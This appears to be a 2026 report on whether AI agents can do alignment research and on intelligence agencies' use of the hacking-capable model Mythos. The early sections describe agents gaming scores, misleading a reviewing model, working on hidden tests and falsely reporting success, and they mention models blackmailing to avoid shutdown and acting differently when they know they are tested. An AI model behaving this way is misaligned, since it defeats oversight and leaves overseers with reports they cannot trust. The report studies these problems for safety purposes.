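The models also haven't shown much originality. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the solutions that models submitted, and it found none with a component new to the research literature. The experts didn't invent anything either, so the tasks may not have required it. But the best experts were clearly better than the models at recognizing when an improvement was due to luck. They first measured how much results varied between identical runs and ignored improvements smaller than that, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

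The models' advantage also depended on having a clear score. On four of the tasks, the researchers hid how they would grade the work, and Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the model because the experts could see their scores, and four tasks are too few to rule out chance. But the result fits what Kirgis and colleagues found.

Chen and colleagues worry that automated research will improve alignment more slowly than capabilities, because feedback on capabilities is easier to get. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because testing each one took only about half an hour of training and a quick evaluation. Some of the failures that matter most may appear only after an AI agent has worked for days, and testing a single idea for preventing them would take many long runs.

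## How can people check safety research done by AI?

In Anthropic's August study, a program scored every attempt the agents made, so they didn't have to persuade anyone that their methods worked. People can check that kind of research fairly well if they also check how the agents earned their scores. Other safety research produces a judgement instead of a score, and a reviewer may approve a mistaken judgement because it looks right.

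### Tasks with a score and tasks without one

The April and August studies both used tasks whose outcomes can be graded. But nobody can test today whether a model will still be honest when it is far more capable and manages a company's accounts, so researchers have to gather indirect evidence and decide how much it proves.

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, call tasks with clear criteria "crisp" and the others "fuzzy". Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to check. Almost anyone can tell whether a photograph shows a bus, even if they couldn't write down the rule they use. Fuzzy tasks are hard to check when human judgement is wrong in a consistent direction. For example, most 19th-century physicists accepted that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, and they gave up the idea only because of experiments and a new theory.

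A single project usually mixes crisp and fuzzy work. An agent that tests whether a model lies can count the false statements, but it also decides which situations to test, how to interpret ambiguous answers and which results to include in the summary. A company therefore can't simply assign crisp projects to AI and fuzzy ones to people.

### Gaming the score

A score is useful only if agents have to do good research to raise it. In April, some agents instead exploited patterns in the test data and weaknesses in the scoring system. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when the researchers fixed one weakness, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely strict, around ten in hundreds of hours of work.

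Wen and colleagues responded by running the search on the chat data, which was hardest to game. They advise others to use entirely new datasets to test any method that agents find, as they did with mathematics and coding.

The August study had more safeguards from the start. After each run, a monitoring model also read the agents' full records, including their written reasoning. Anthropic reports that it confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of the 39, the agent repeated the same training hoping for a luckier score, and in eight it tried to mislead the model that reviewed its proposal. Only one of the 39 ranked in the top three for the failure it addressed, and none became a method that Anthropic reported.

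Repeating an experiment and keeping the best result can raise a score without improving the method. Suppose a method's true score is 50, but luck typically moves each result by about 3 points in either direction. The best of 20 identical runs will then score about 55 or 56. If researchers test that best run again on new data, most of the extra points should disappear.

The 2.4% figure counts only the cheating the monitor caught. The monitor used Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, so it may have had the same blind spots. Anthropic adds that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent more intent on its score might tamper with the scoring or report only its best runs.

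The people in charge can miss this behaviour when the score rises steadily. In another 2026 experiment, a team of Claude agents spent about 16 hours teaching a model new combinations of concepts. The score climbed in regular steps, and the researcher thought the agents had stayed focused and done valuable work. But a closer look at what individual agents had said and done partway through the run showed that one had dropped its own experiment to copy a competitor's. Another had stopped using the practice test and was working directly on the hidden one. A third had submitted more than ten nearly identical attempts in a row, hoping to get lucky. The run still produced useful results.

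The same team got its best work from a run in which the scoring failed. The agents reached the maximum score almost immediately, so they made harder tests and used them to improve their methods. But their reports became less clear as the run went on, which made even the good work hard to check.

Scoring a task that depends on judgement doesn't make it outcome-gradable if the judge is unreliable. The team also tried this kind of scoring, by having an AI model grade a written argument. The agents noticed that the grades varied by chance, so they submitted nearly the same text about 150 times to try to get a higher one. When the researchers asked them to concentrate on good research, they mostly kept trying to raise their score.

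### Mistakes that reviewers don't notice

Human judges are fallible too, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that training can turn their weaknesses into a serious problem. Suppose agents write safety reports and are trained on which ones reviewers approve. The reviewers always check the arithmetic but seldom ask whether the test questions resemble real use. Over time, without any agent lying or attempting sabotage, the arithmetic becomes flawless while the test questions stay as poor as before. The reviewers find fewer mistakes and conclude that the reports have become reliable.

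Agents may make mistakes that reviewers don't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" when the model under test can see it, which gives the test away. A human researcher is unlikely to do this. Agents can also produce far more research than people have time to read carefully. Later, their arguments may depend on ideas that no human reviewer understands.

If a safety assessment wrongly clears a dangerous model, the company may discover the error only after releasing the model. Human researchers also make mistakes, and science has progressed despite them, but physicists could test their ideas about light without endangering anyone. Alignment researchers can still learn from mistakes on weaker models, though those lessons may not apply to a much more capable one.

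Experiments that are each correct can together lead to a wrong conclusion. For example, a company might estimate a 50% chance that its next model is secretly working against it, then run ten experiments. A trustworthy model would pass all ten, while a deceptive one would have a 50% chance of passing each. If the experiments are independent, a deceptive model would pass all ten only about once in 1,000 tries, so ten passes would reduce the estimated risk from 50% to about 0.1%.

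Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten experiments rest on the same mistaken assumption, in which case any deceptive model would pass them all. The chance that a deceptive model passes everything is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5^10, or about 0.101. After ten passes, the estimated risk is 0.101 / (1 + 0.101), or about 9%, which is roughly 90 times higher than before even though the results are the same. Agents built on one model are especially likely to share assumptions, because they have the same training and weights.

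Nobody has shown by experiment that AI-generated alignment research contains more hidden errors than human research after review. Bowkis and colleagues say only that it could, and they accept that many current errors are fairly easy to catch. But tests already show some of the behaviour they worry about. They cite developers' own tests on unsolvable coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. The agent that Kirgis and colleagues tested on open-ended questions also presented weak results as real findings.

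Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways to make agents better at hard judgements. Developers could train them on related questions with known answers, such as predicting the results of finished experiments, and hope that the skill carries over. But to confirm that it had, they would need a way to grade the hard judgements. Alternatively, they could divide a hard judgement into smaller ones that people can check. Some of the smaller judgements may still be hard, and somebody has to combine them and account for any assumptions they share.

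Researchers can test a method for checking AI's work by having non-experts use it on questions that normally only experts can answer. If the non-experts reach the right answers more often with the method than without it, that is evidence that it works, though it may still fail on questions that experts can't answer.

### Can more research make up for weak judgement?

Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's disbanded alignment team and now works at Anthropic, is more optimistic. Leike's essay looking back on 2025, *Alignment is not solved*, argues that the problem "increasingly looks solvable". It cites automated audits in which Anthropic's models behaved much better by the end of that year, often after simple changes to their training. In one group of tests, where earlier models had resorted to blackmail to avoid a shutdown, bad behaviour fell to almost zero.

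Leike still favours OpenAI's 2023 plan, in which a trustworthy, roughly human-level AI researcher works out how to align stronger systems. Leike argues that people could read and understand such a model's work because alignment research is their own field.

That leaves research taste, the judgement about which questions and results matter. Leike suggests training models on examples of good taste. If that isn't enough, models could try many ideas, including poor ones. Researchers could then filter the results and have models replicate the most interesting ones many times. Even if neither approach works, Leike expects a large gain from automating the engineering, because choices based on taste take up only a small part of alignment researchers' time.

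How long a task takes is a poor guide to its importance. A researcher may need an afternoon to choose what to measure and six months to measure it, but the measurements are of little use if the choice was wrong. Leike also acknowledges that Anthropic made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025, even though much of its research on supervising AI focused on them. He adds that current alignment work is still on "easy mode" because people can understand what the models produce.

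Repeating an experiment helps rule out chance results, but it doesn't correct a faulty design. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which set such a low limit on how much text other models could produce that 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the other models could do. Repeating the experiment with the same limit would probably have confirmed the finding.

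The example comes from a study of whether AI could do the work of Epoch AI's staff. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the study's October round in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The two leading models met an average of 65% of the requirements that Epoch would set for an employee. They did better on clearly defined work such as coding than on work that needed judgement. They could suggest promising research directions, for example, but had trouble turning them into practical experiments.

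Epoch repeated the study in November with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that once more none of the six met its standard for employees. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

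These results weaken Leike's argument about volume. An agent's habit of relying on its first attempt may be easy to correct, because people can require several. But if a company generates 1,000 results and asks a model to choose the best ten, the model's preference for its own kind of work may determine which ones people see. A model from another developer might choose better, and people could check a random sample of the rejected results. Epoch's tasks weren't alignment research, but the best model in the TASTE study was also only slightly better than chance at predicting which safety proposals researchers would prefer.

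A reader commenting on Leike's essay points out that human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes and criticize one another, and that a field that depends on one model, or a few similar ones, loses much of that protection. The reader adds that researchers make small judgements throughout a project, so checking them all is impractical.

Epoch's study also partly supports Leike's view. Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task from the study because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. Other tasks may follow one at a time, as Leike expects. But charts are easy to check, so automating them is weak evidence of when models will be good at judging safety.

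### Looking inside the model

Reviewers would depend less on an agent's reports if they could see what the model was thinking as it worked. Anthropic's monitor read the agents' written reasoning for this purpose in August, but written reasoning is becoming weaker evidence of what a model is thinking. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is also harder to monitor than an earlier model's.

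Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a model. A model's internal activity consists of long lists of numbers that mean nothing to a human reader. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that translates these lists into text. One copy of the model describes a list in words, and a second copy tries to rebuild the list from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt list is close to the original.

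If a friend can make a good copy of a painting from your description over the telephone, the description must have contained a lot of information about the painting. But some details could still be wrong, and the tool's training doesn't directly reward truthful descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore used other methods to check its descriptions.

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was in a test but didn't say so. A reviewer who read only the model's answers and written reasoning would have missed them. Models increasingly recognise when they are in a test, which weakens the evidence from tests because a model may behave better when it thinks somebody is watching.

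In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team said it bases some of its monitors for deployed models on tools of this kind, but that the tools weren't yet reliable enough to be a main defence. According to Lindsey, the team has shifted from trying to explain models completely to work that can help safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. For now, an alarming translation is a good reason to investigate a model, but translations alone aren't enough to show that a model is safe.

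### What people can hand over now

People can hand a task over to AI when something other than a reviewer's opinion will expose a mistake before it does serious harm. By this standard, AI agents can already write and run experiments, search for training methods that reduce known failures, look for bad behaviour in conversation records, and repeat one another's results. They can also propose ideas, since a poor idea that fails a fair test wastes only computing power. People still have to choose the tests, keep some hidden from the agents, and read a sample of the agents' records even when the scores look good.

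Companies should not yet let AI decide what to measure, whether good behaviour in today's model will last in a more capable one, or whether the evidence as a whole shows that a model is safe to release. AI can help by collecting evidence, looking for shared assumptions and arguing against a favourable conclusion. People will sometimes get these decisions wrong too, but nobody has shown that AI systems make them more reliably, and that will be hard to show without a dependable way to grade the answers.

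## Do militaries and intelligence agencies use these systems first?

The US National Security Agency (NSA) was using Claude Mythos in April 2026, the same month as the first companies and about two months before the civilian agency that helps hospitals and power plants defend themselves. Press reports suggest that the NSA used the model to test American systems before exploring how to break into foreign ones. Much of the agency's work is secret, so the public evidence gives only a partial answer.

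### Why states might attack first

The same AI model can find a flaw in a bank's software for a spy who wants to read the bank's records or for an engineer who wants to repair it. The spy then needs only one working exploit, while the engineer still has to write a patch and get every branch to install it.

States also have money, secrecy and legal power that most defenders lack. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, describes a secret $9 billion request for the chips that spy agencies need to run the latest models. The request is worth 90 times the free model use that Anthropic promised defenders in Project Glasswing. However, the chips would serve all kinds of intelligence work, and Congress still had to approve the money. Spy agencies can also keep their discoveries secret for years, and a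 government can restrict a developer's exports or exclude it from contracts, as the United States did to Anthropic in 2026.

Some politicians openly want spy agencies to have early access to advanced AI. In Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026), Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, argues that they should get early access to models that could help with both hacking and defence.

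The objection is much stronger for software repair than for alignment research. A training method that makes a model less deceptive doesn't give anyone a way into a foreign network, though a military might want it for its own models.

### Who had Mythos, and when

Anthropic initially gave Mythos Preview to around 40 organizations and publicly named 12 of them. On 19 April, Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) cited two sources who said the NSA was using the model too. The NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, spies on foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks. Its British counterpart had access through the UK's AI Security Institute.

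CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, at first had no access to Mythos. Anthropic had briefed it on what the model could do, according to Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), and a testing centre in the Commerce Department was reportedly already trying the model. DiMolfetta's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026) reports that the agency got full access only around 10 June and still had no clear White House guidance on using it. By 7 July, CISA was reportedly scanning government code for flaws (Stanciuc, *US cyber agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos to audit government code*, 2026).

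The delay may have been due more to CISA's weakness than to any plan to put the military first. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reports that CISA had lost roughly a third of its staff since the start of 2025. One of its sources attributes the cuts to President Trump's anger at a former director who had called the 2020 election secure. Axios could not establish whether the turmoil delayed CISA's access. Whatever its cause, the delay affected the utilities and hospitals that look to CISA for advice, but not the NSA.

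Large software companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, had the model in April, and the Glasswing search found thousands of serious flaws within about a month. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection, that defenders get a model only after the military has finished with it.

Unlike ordinary companies, spy agencies need separate data centres, because their classified networks never connect to the public internet. In May those data centres lacked the newest chips. The New York Times reported that the shortage kept the CIA and the NSA from testing or using the latest versions of ChatGPT on those networks. New funding would not have solved this quickly, because cloud companies would still have had to build the data centres.

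### What the NSA did with the model

The NSA first tried Mythos on its own systems and then looked for vulnerabilities in Microsoft's, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* (Curry, 2026). The first step was red-teaming, in which authorized testers attack a network so that its owner can fix the weaknesses they find.

Senator Mark Warner's account of the results spread in June. He said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) gives a narrower account from a single unnamed official who spoke to the Associated Press. The official said the model found flaws in highly sensitive systems within hours, but didn't say it exploited them that fast. Another official reportedly said that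 Warner had misunderstood the director.

Even the narrower account describes valuable defensive work that an outside company could not easily do. Few people are allowed to look inside classified networks, so a programme to secure all important American software has to involve agencies such as the NSA. Militaries also fund defensive work outside those networks, as DARPA did with its AI Cyber Challenge.

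The evidence of offensive use is less clear. In June the Financial Times reported that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA to help it use Mythos for offensive operations. *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos* (Paganini, 2026) says two people familiar with the arrangement thought the model would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China or Iran. The newspaper could not determine whether the engineers took part in live operations or only set up and customized the model. The NSA would neither confirm nor deny the report.

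Two months later the work still sounded experimental. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) cites officials who told The New York Times that the agency was testing the defences of American military networks and evaluating how well Mythos could find weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. None of these reports shows that the NSA has used the model to attack anyone, but they don't rule it out, since successful spying operations normally stay secret.

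A person close to Anthropic defended the arrangement to the Financial Times, arguing that building a good attack is the best way to build a good defence. Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* describes a related argument that America's adversaries will surely use such models too. Paganini accepts that this argument has some merit, but objects that no one has confirmed any legal framework or congressional oversight for the arrangement.

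The defence works well for red-teaming, where the owner repairs the flaws that testers find, but less well for spying. If the NSA reads an Iranian ministry's email through a flaw in mail server software, it needs that flaw to stay unrepaired, and an American hospital may run the same software.

### The White House limits

The government soon disrupted its own work by using its power over developers. On 12 June, after a dispute over a reported jailbreak, the administration used export controls to force Anthropic to disable Mythos 5 (the successor to Mythos Preview) and its public counterpart, Fable 5, worldwide. It justified the controls on national-security grounds.

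Parts of the NSA then lost access to Mythos 5. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* reports that the agency may still have been able to use earlier versions. But an official reportedly said that the agency's red teams had lost Mythos altogether, because their authority to use it came from Project Glasswing. The limits seem to have interrupted some of the NSA's most clearly defensive work.

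*Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (Moon, 2026) reports that by 27 June the government was letting Anthropic restore Mythos to selected organizations. By August it had also lifted the restrictions that affected the NSA. The episode looks more like parts of one government pursuing conflicting aims than a settled plan to attack first, since a government with such a plan would hardly have cut off its own signals intelligence agency.

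### Tell the maker, or keep the flaw?

When a US agency finds a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about, the government has a procedure for deciding what to do with it. This is the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, where "equities" means the interests that different agencies have in the decision. The White House published its rules in November 2017:

1. The agency reports the flaw to a secretariat, which the NSA runs.
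2. The secretariat tells the other agencies, and each one with an interest in the flaw says whether it would disclose or keep it.
3. If they disagree, a board with members from about ten departments and agencies tries to reach consensus and otherwise votes. The members include the Treasury, Commerce, Homeland Security, the Defense Department and the CIA.
4. An agency that objects to the decision can take it to the National Security Council.
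5. If the government decides to disclose the flaw, it normally tells the maker within seven working days. If it keeps the flaw, the board considers it again a year later.

The board asks how many people use the software, how much damage an attacker could do, whether the maker can repair it, and how likely others are to find the flaw. It weighs the answers against the flaw's value for spying, law enforcement or military operations. It can also choose an option between disclosure and secrecy, such as telling people how to protect themselves without explaining the flaw.

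The process has weaknesses. The NSA runs its secretariat but also wants to use some of the flaws. Agencies can leave out flaws they have promised a partner or supplier to keep secret, and outsiders can't check individual decisions.

Wrongly keeping a software flaw secret can harm the public. The NSA reportedly used EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in Microsoft Windows, for more than five years and told Microsoft about the flaw only after losing control of the exploit. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit in April, and in May the WannaCry attack used it to lock computers around the world, including many in British hospitals that had not installed the patch.

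AI can find too many flaws for officials from ten departments to debate one at a time. The government's first public count listed 39 vulnerabilities that it had disclosed through the process in 2023, while Mythos produced 23,019 suspected flaws in open-source projects within weeks. To handle thousands of flaws, officials would need a general rule, such as disclosing everything in widely used software unless an agency makes a case for an exception. The NSA has not said publicly how many flaws it has found with Mythos or how many it has disclosed.

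*Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the abstract of an article by Melissa Hathaway, who has advised two presidents on cybersecurity. Hathaway sees growing tension between offensive and defensive interests and wants governments to invest in automated repair before adversaries exploit the flaws that AI is exposing.

### How long does a secret last?

Keeping a flaw is worth more if nobody else is likely to find it. Suppose that others find it with probability *r* in any year. It then stays secret for *t* years with this probability:

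chance of staying secret = (1 − *r*)^*t*

In 2017 Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research organization RAND studied a collection of more than 200 zero-day exploits. They estimated that outsiders would find and disclose about 5.7% of such a stockpile within a year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris reached a higher figure the same year. In their set of more than 4,300 vulnerabilities, people had independently discovered 15% to 20% at least twice within a year.

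Nobody has measured the rate now that AI systems are searching the same code. The 50% in the last row is only an illustration:

| Yearly chance that others find the flaw | Still secret after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 94% | 84% | 75% |
| 20% | 80% | 51% | 33% |
| 50% | 50% | 13% | 3% |

A higher rate of rediscovery makes a hidden flaw less useful and more dangerous to the country that hides it. At RAND's rate, an agency that hides 100 flaws can expect 75 to remain unknown to outsiders after five years. At 50% a year, three would. In the first year, outsiders would find about six of the flaws at RAND's rate and 50 at the higher one, and some of those outsiders would be criminals or rival states.

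RAND's figure was probably too low even in 2017, because the researchers could count only discoveries that became public, not those a rival agency kept secret. RAND also estimated that the average flaw in the collection stayed publicly unknown for 6.9 years, whereas a constant rate of 5.7% a year would give about 17 years. AI has probably raised the rate since, as the two same-day reports of the PHP fault suggest.

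The formula treats all flaws alike, although an obvious mistake will usually be found before a subtle one. It also measures how long an agency is the only one that knows about a flaw, not how long the flaw can be exploited. If China finds a flaw that the NSA is using, both can exploit it until the maker releases a patch and people install it. That may suit the NSA, but it leaves American users exposed to China.

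### Replacing lost flaws

Cheap discovery also helps a state replace the flaws it loses. To maintain a stock of 100, an agency needs about six new ones a year at RAND's rate and 50 at the higher rate. Paganini reports that Mythos Preview produced a complete exploit for a complex Linux target in under a day for less than $2,000. At that price, 50 would cost less than $100,000, a trivial sum for a state. The real cost would be higher because the agency also has to pay for failed attempts and for people to test each exploit against its target systems.

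Small Wars Journal (2026) describes the result as a move from separate break-ins to continuous discovery of vulnerabilities. An agency that could keep finding new vulnerabilities wouldn't need to keep a large stockpile of old ones.

Such an agency would also have a reason to attack sooner. If it waits six months before using a flaw, the risk that others find it in that time is 3% at RAND's rate and 29% at the higher rate. In a crisis between two countries, that could push both to break into each other's networks before their exploits stop working. Geenens, the Radware executive, made a similar point about attackers in general.

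So frequent rediscovery is a strong reason not to hoard flaws, but only a weak reason not to attack. How much it helps defenders depends on whether the flaws get fixed. If makers patch quickly and users install the patches, states can't use the disclosed flaws, and new ones become harder to find. Clive Robinson, a reader commenting on Schneier's post about Hathaway's article, expects this to happen. Robinson thinks AI is exposing decades of neglected mistakes and that fewer will turn up after a large clean-up. But most of the open-source flaws that Anthropic has reported still have no patch, so attackers still have many to use.

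### Early access and Gold Eagle

On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gives the government a role in access to models and in repair. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack.

Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the NSA's director decides which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, whom the government can help choose. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out using these provisions to require a licence for new models.

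The order comes close to making what the objection describes official policy. A developer that takes part could give the NSA a model a month before giving it to the companies that would use it to repair their software. The Glasswing partners' first month shows how many flaws a capable model can find in that time. The government could spend the month testing the model and preparing defenders, but the order does not prohibit the NSA from also looking for flaws to exploit.

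NSA deputy director Tim Kosiba said in August, "We want access to all the models," according to Defense One. He didn't say which companies were taking part or whether any had shared an unreleased model. A related directive from June instructed defence and intelligence agencies to get the most advanced models to their staff without delay, and encouraged the government not to depend on a single supplier.

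The order also created a clearinghouse for software flaws, which the White House (2026) launched in July under the name Gold Eagle. CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* reports that the Treasury manages it, that CISA and the Defense Department contribute, and that officials planned to use Mythos and other closed models to search for flaws.

*AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Wiley Rein, explains how Gold Eagle works. Companies and researchers submit flaws they found with AI. Gold Eagle checks the reports, merges duplicates and decides which flaws are most urgent. It then passes the details to the software's maker through an existing disclosure platform at Carnegie Mellon University.

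This could spare maintainers the burden of reading about the same flaw several times. It does less to address the shortage of people to write patches. The order's grant provision concerns tools for detecting vulnerabilities, although repair is the slower step. The White House said at the launch that Gold Eagle was already receiving and prioritizing flaws, but gave no figures for repairs.

GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* points out that companies also have to trust the system before they will report to it. A company that reports an unpatched flaw is describing a way into its product to a body in which the Defense Department takes part. The order doesn't forbid the NSA to use what companies report, and a clear public ban would give companies a better reason to share. Companies also worried about liability, because the 2015 law that protects them when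 they share such information was due to expire on 30 September unless Congress renewed it.

### Can a developer refuse the military?

If developers could attach firm conditions to their models, they might be able to limit even military customers to defensive uses. Anthropic tried to set two conditions, neither related to hacking, and the resulting dispute shows how much a developer can lose by trying.

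Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the events described in the court's opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still barred them from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Defense Department, ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree, and the company refused. On 3 March he declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a "significant supply chain risk", and three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

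The department said it feared Anthropic might disable the software. It pointed to the company's ability to change Claude's safeguards and weights. It also cited an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation abroad, which press reports identify as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding and said it had no remote "kill switch".

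The NSA kept using Mythos throughout the spring, even though the agency belongs to the same department. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, authorized this. The New York Times reported that the contract officials were finalizing in May left out the "any lawful use" language and barred the NSA from using the model on Americans' data. Spy agencies could easily accept that restriction because the law already limits how they collect information about Americans. Several other large technology companies had accepted "any lawful use" in their deals with the Pentagon. Anthropic could therefore negotiate limits with the NSA, which badly wanted its model, but the Pentagon could buy from other companies.

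The government had labelled Anthropic a risk under two different laws, and the courts ruled differently on each designation. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set aside one, and its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's evidence "slim". On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other, which was made under a broader 2018 law. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court said that balancing the risks of new technology was part of the Secretary's job.

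The majority accepted that Anthropic meant well but held that its motives were irrelevant. The law covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product so that it no longer does what the department needs, and Anthropic shapes what Claude will do each time it trains a new version. Judge Karen Henderson disagreed, arguing that the law was aimed at sabotage and deception, and that a company which openly enforces the limits in its contract is guilty of neither. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

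The ruling puts developers at a disadvantage if they keep their conditions, though it doesn't force them to remove any. As a normal part of making AI safer, developers also retrain their models to fix bad behaviour and block new kinds of misuse. Under the majority's reasoning, that continuing control can justify excluding them.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in the government's favour in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

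## How soon do rivals have the same capability, and does it favour attackers?

A developer can restrict access to a model's abilities only until someone else offers a similar model. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. Just under five months later, anyone could download a Chinese model that built exploits almost as well as Claude Mythos Preview.

### How researchers measure the lag

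Researchers estimate how far open-weight models trail closed ones by giving both the same tests. They take the best open model's score, find when closed models first scored about as well, and count the months between the two results.

Epoch AI compares models using an index of cybersecurity tests. In October 2026 the best open-weight model on the index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu AI (known abroad as Z.ai), scored 160, according to Mantell and Stewart. This was between the scores of two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), and a little below Mythos Preview (165). Lee and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, therefore estimated a lag of six to seven months. By October, the best closed models had reached 171. Some of the scores come from only a few tests, so the estimate is rough.

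Epoch counted back from October, but GLM-5.3's weights had been available since about the end of August. Counting between release dates, the same scores give a lag of four to six months. That figure is more useful to defenders because it estimates how long a new closed model's abilities are likely to stay out of public hands.

In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared release dates and put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a similar lag for GLM-5.3's predecessor. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) matched that model, released in June, with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. For general ability, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and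 four in May 2026.

The gap between open and closed models varies widely by task, which an average doesn't show. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.2 was about as skilled as leading closed models on short, well-defined problems but solved none of the long attack scenarios, where each step depends on the one before (*Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, 2026). Pogorelec reports that GLM-5.3 later completed some multistage attacks (*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, 2026). In a separate evaluation, it broke its instructions.

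Money can also make up for some of the lag. Lyptus Research measures the length of the hacking tasks a model can complete by how long a human expert would need for them. The news site The Decoder reports that this length has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and that open models trail the best closed models by about 5.7 months. So open models can handle tasks about half as long. But when Lyptus let one closed model read and write five times as much text on each task, the length rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5, which equals about ten months of progress at the usual rate. If open models respond in the same way, a state that can pay for long runs is less far behind than a petty criminal using the same model.

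These estimates cover only models the public can test. A foreign government may have a better model that it hasn't released, and a thief who stole a closed model's weights would have no lag.

### When did open models catch up with Mythos?

If Epoch's lag of six to seven months held from 7 April, an open model would match Mythos Preview between early October and early November. AISI's wider range would put the date anywhere from early August to early November. Tests of four open models show how the forecast turned out:

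| Open-weight model | Weights available | Months after Mythos Preview | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | June | 2 | Similar to Claude Opus 4.6, from February |
| Kimi K3 | Due by 27 July | Under 4 | Built no complete exploits |
| GLM-5.3 | About the end of August | Under 5 | Close to Mythos Preview at building exploits |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November | About 7 | Comparable to Mythos 5, from June, on simulated networks |

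*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested whether Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could write exploits for 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. The model never got as far as running its own code on the target. The best American models did so on about 20 of the 41.

The institutes also had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network of about 20 computers, a 32-step task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest models did so in six and seven.

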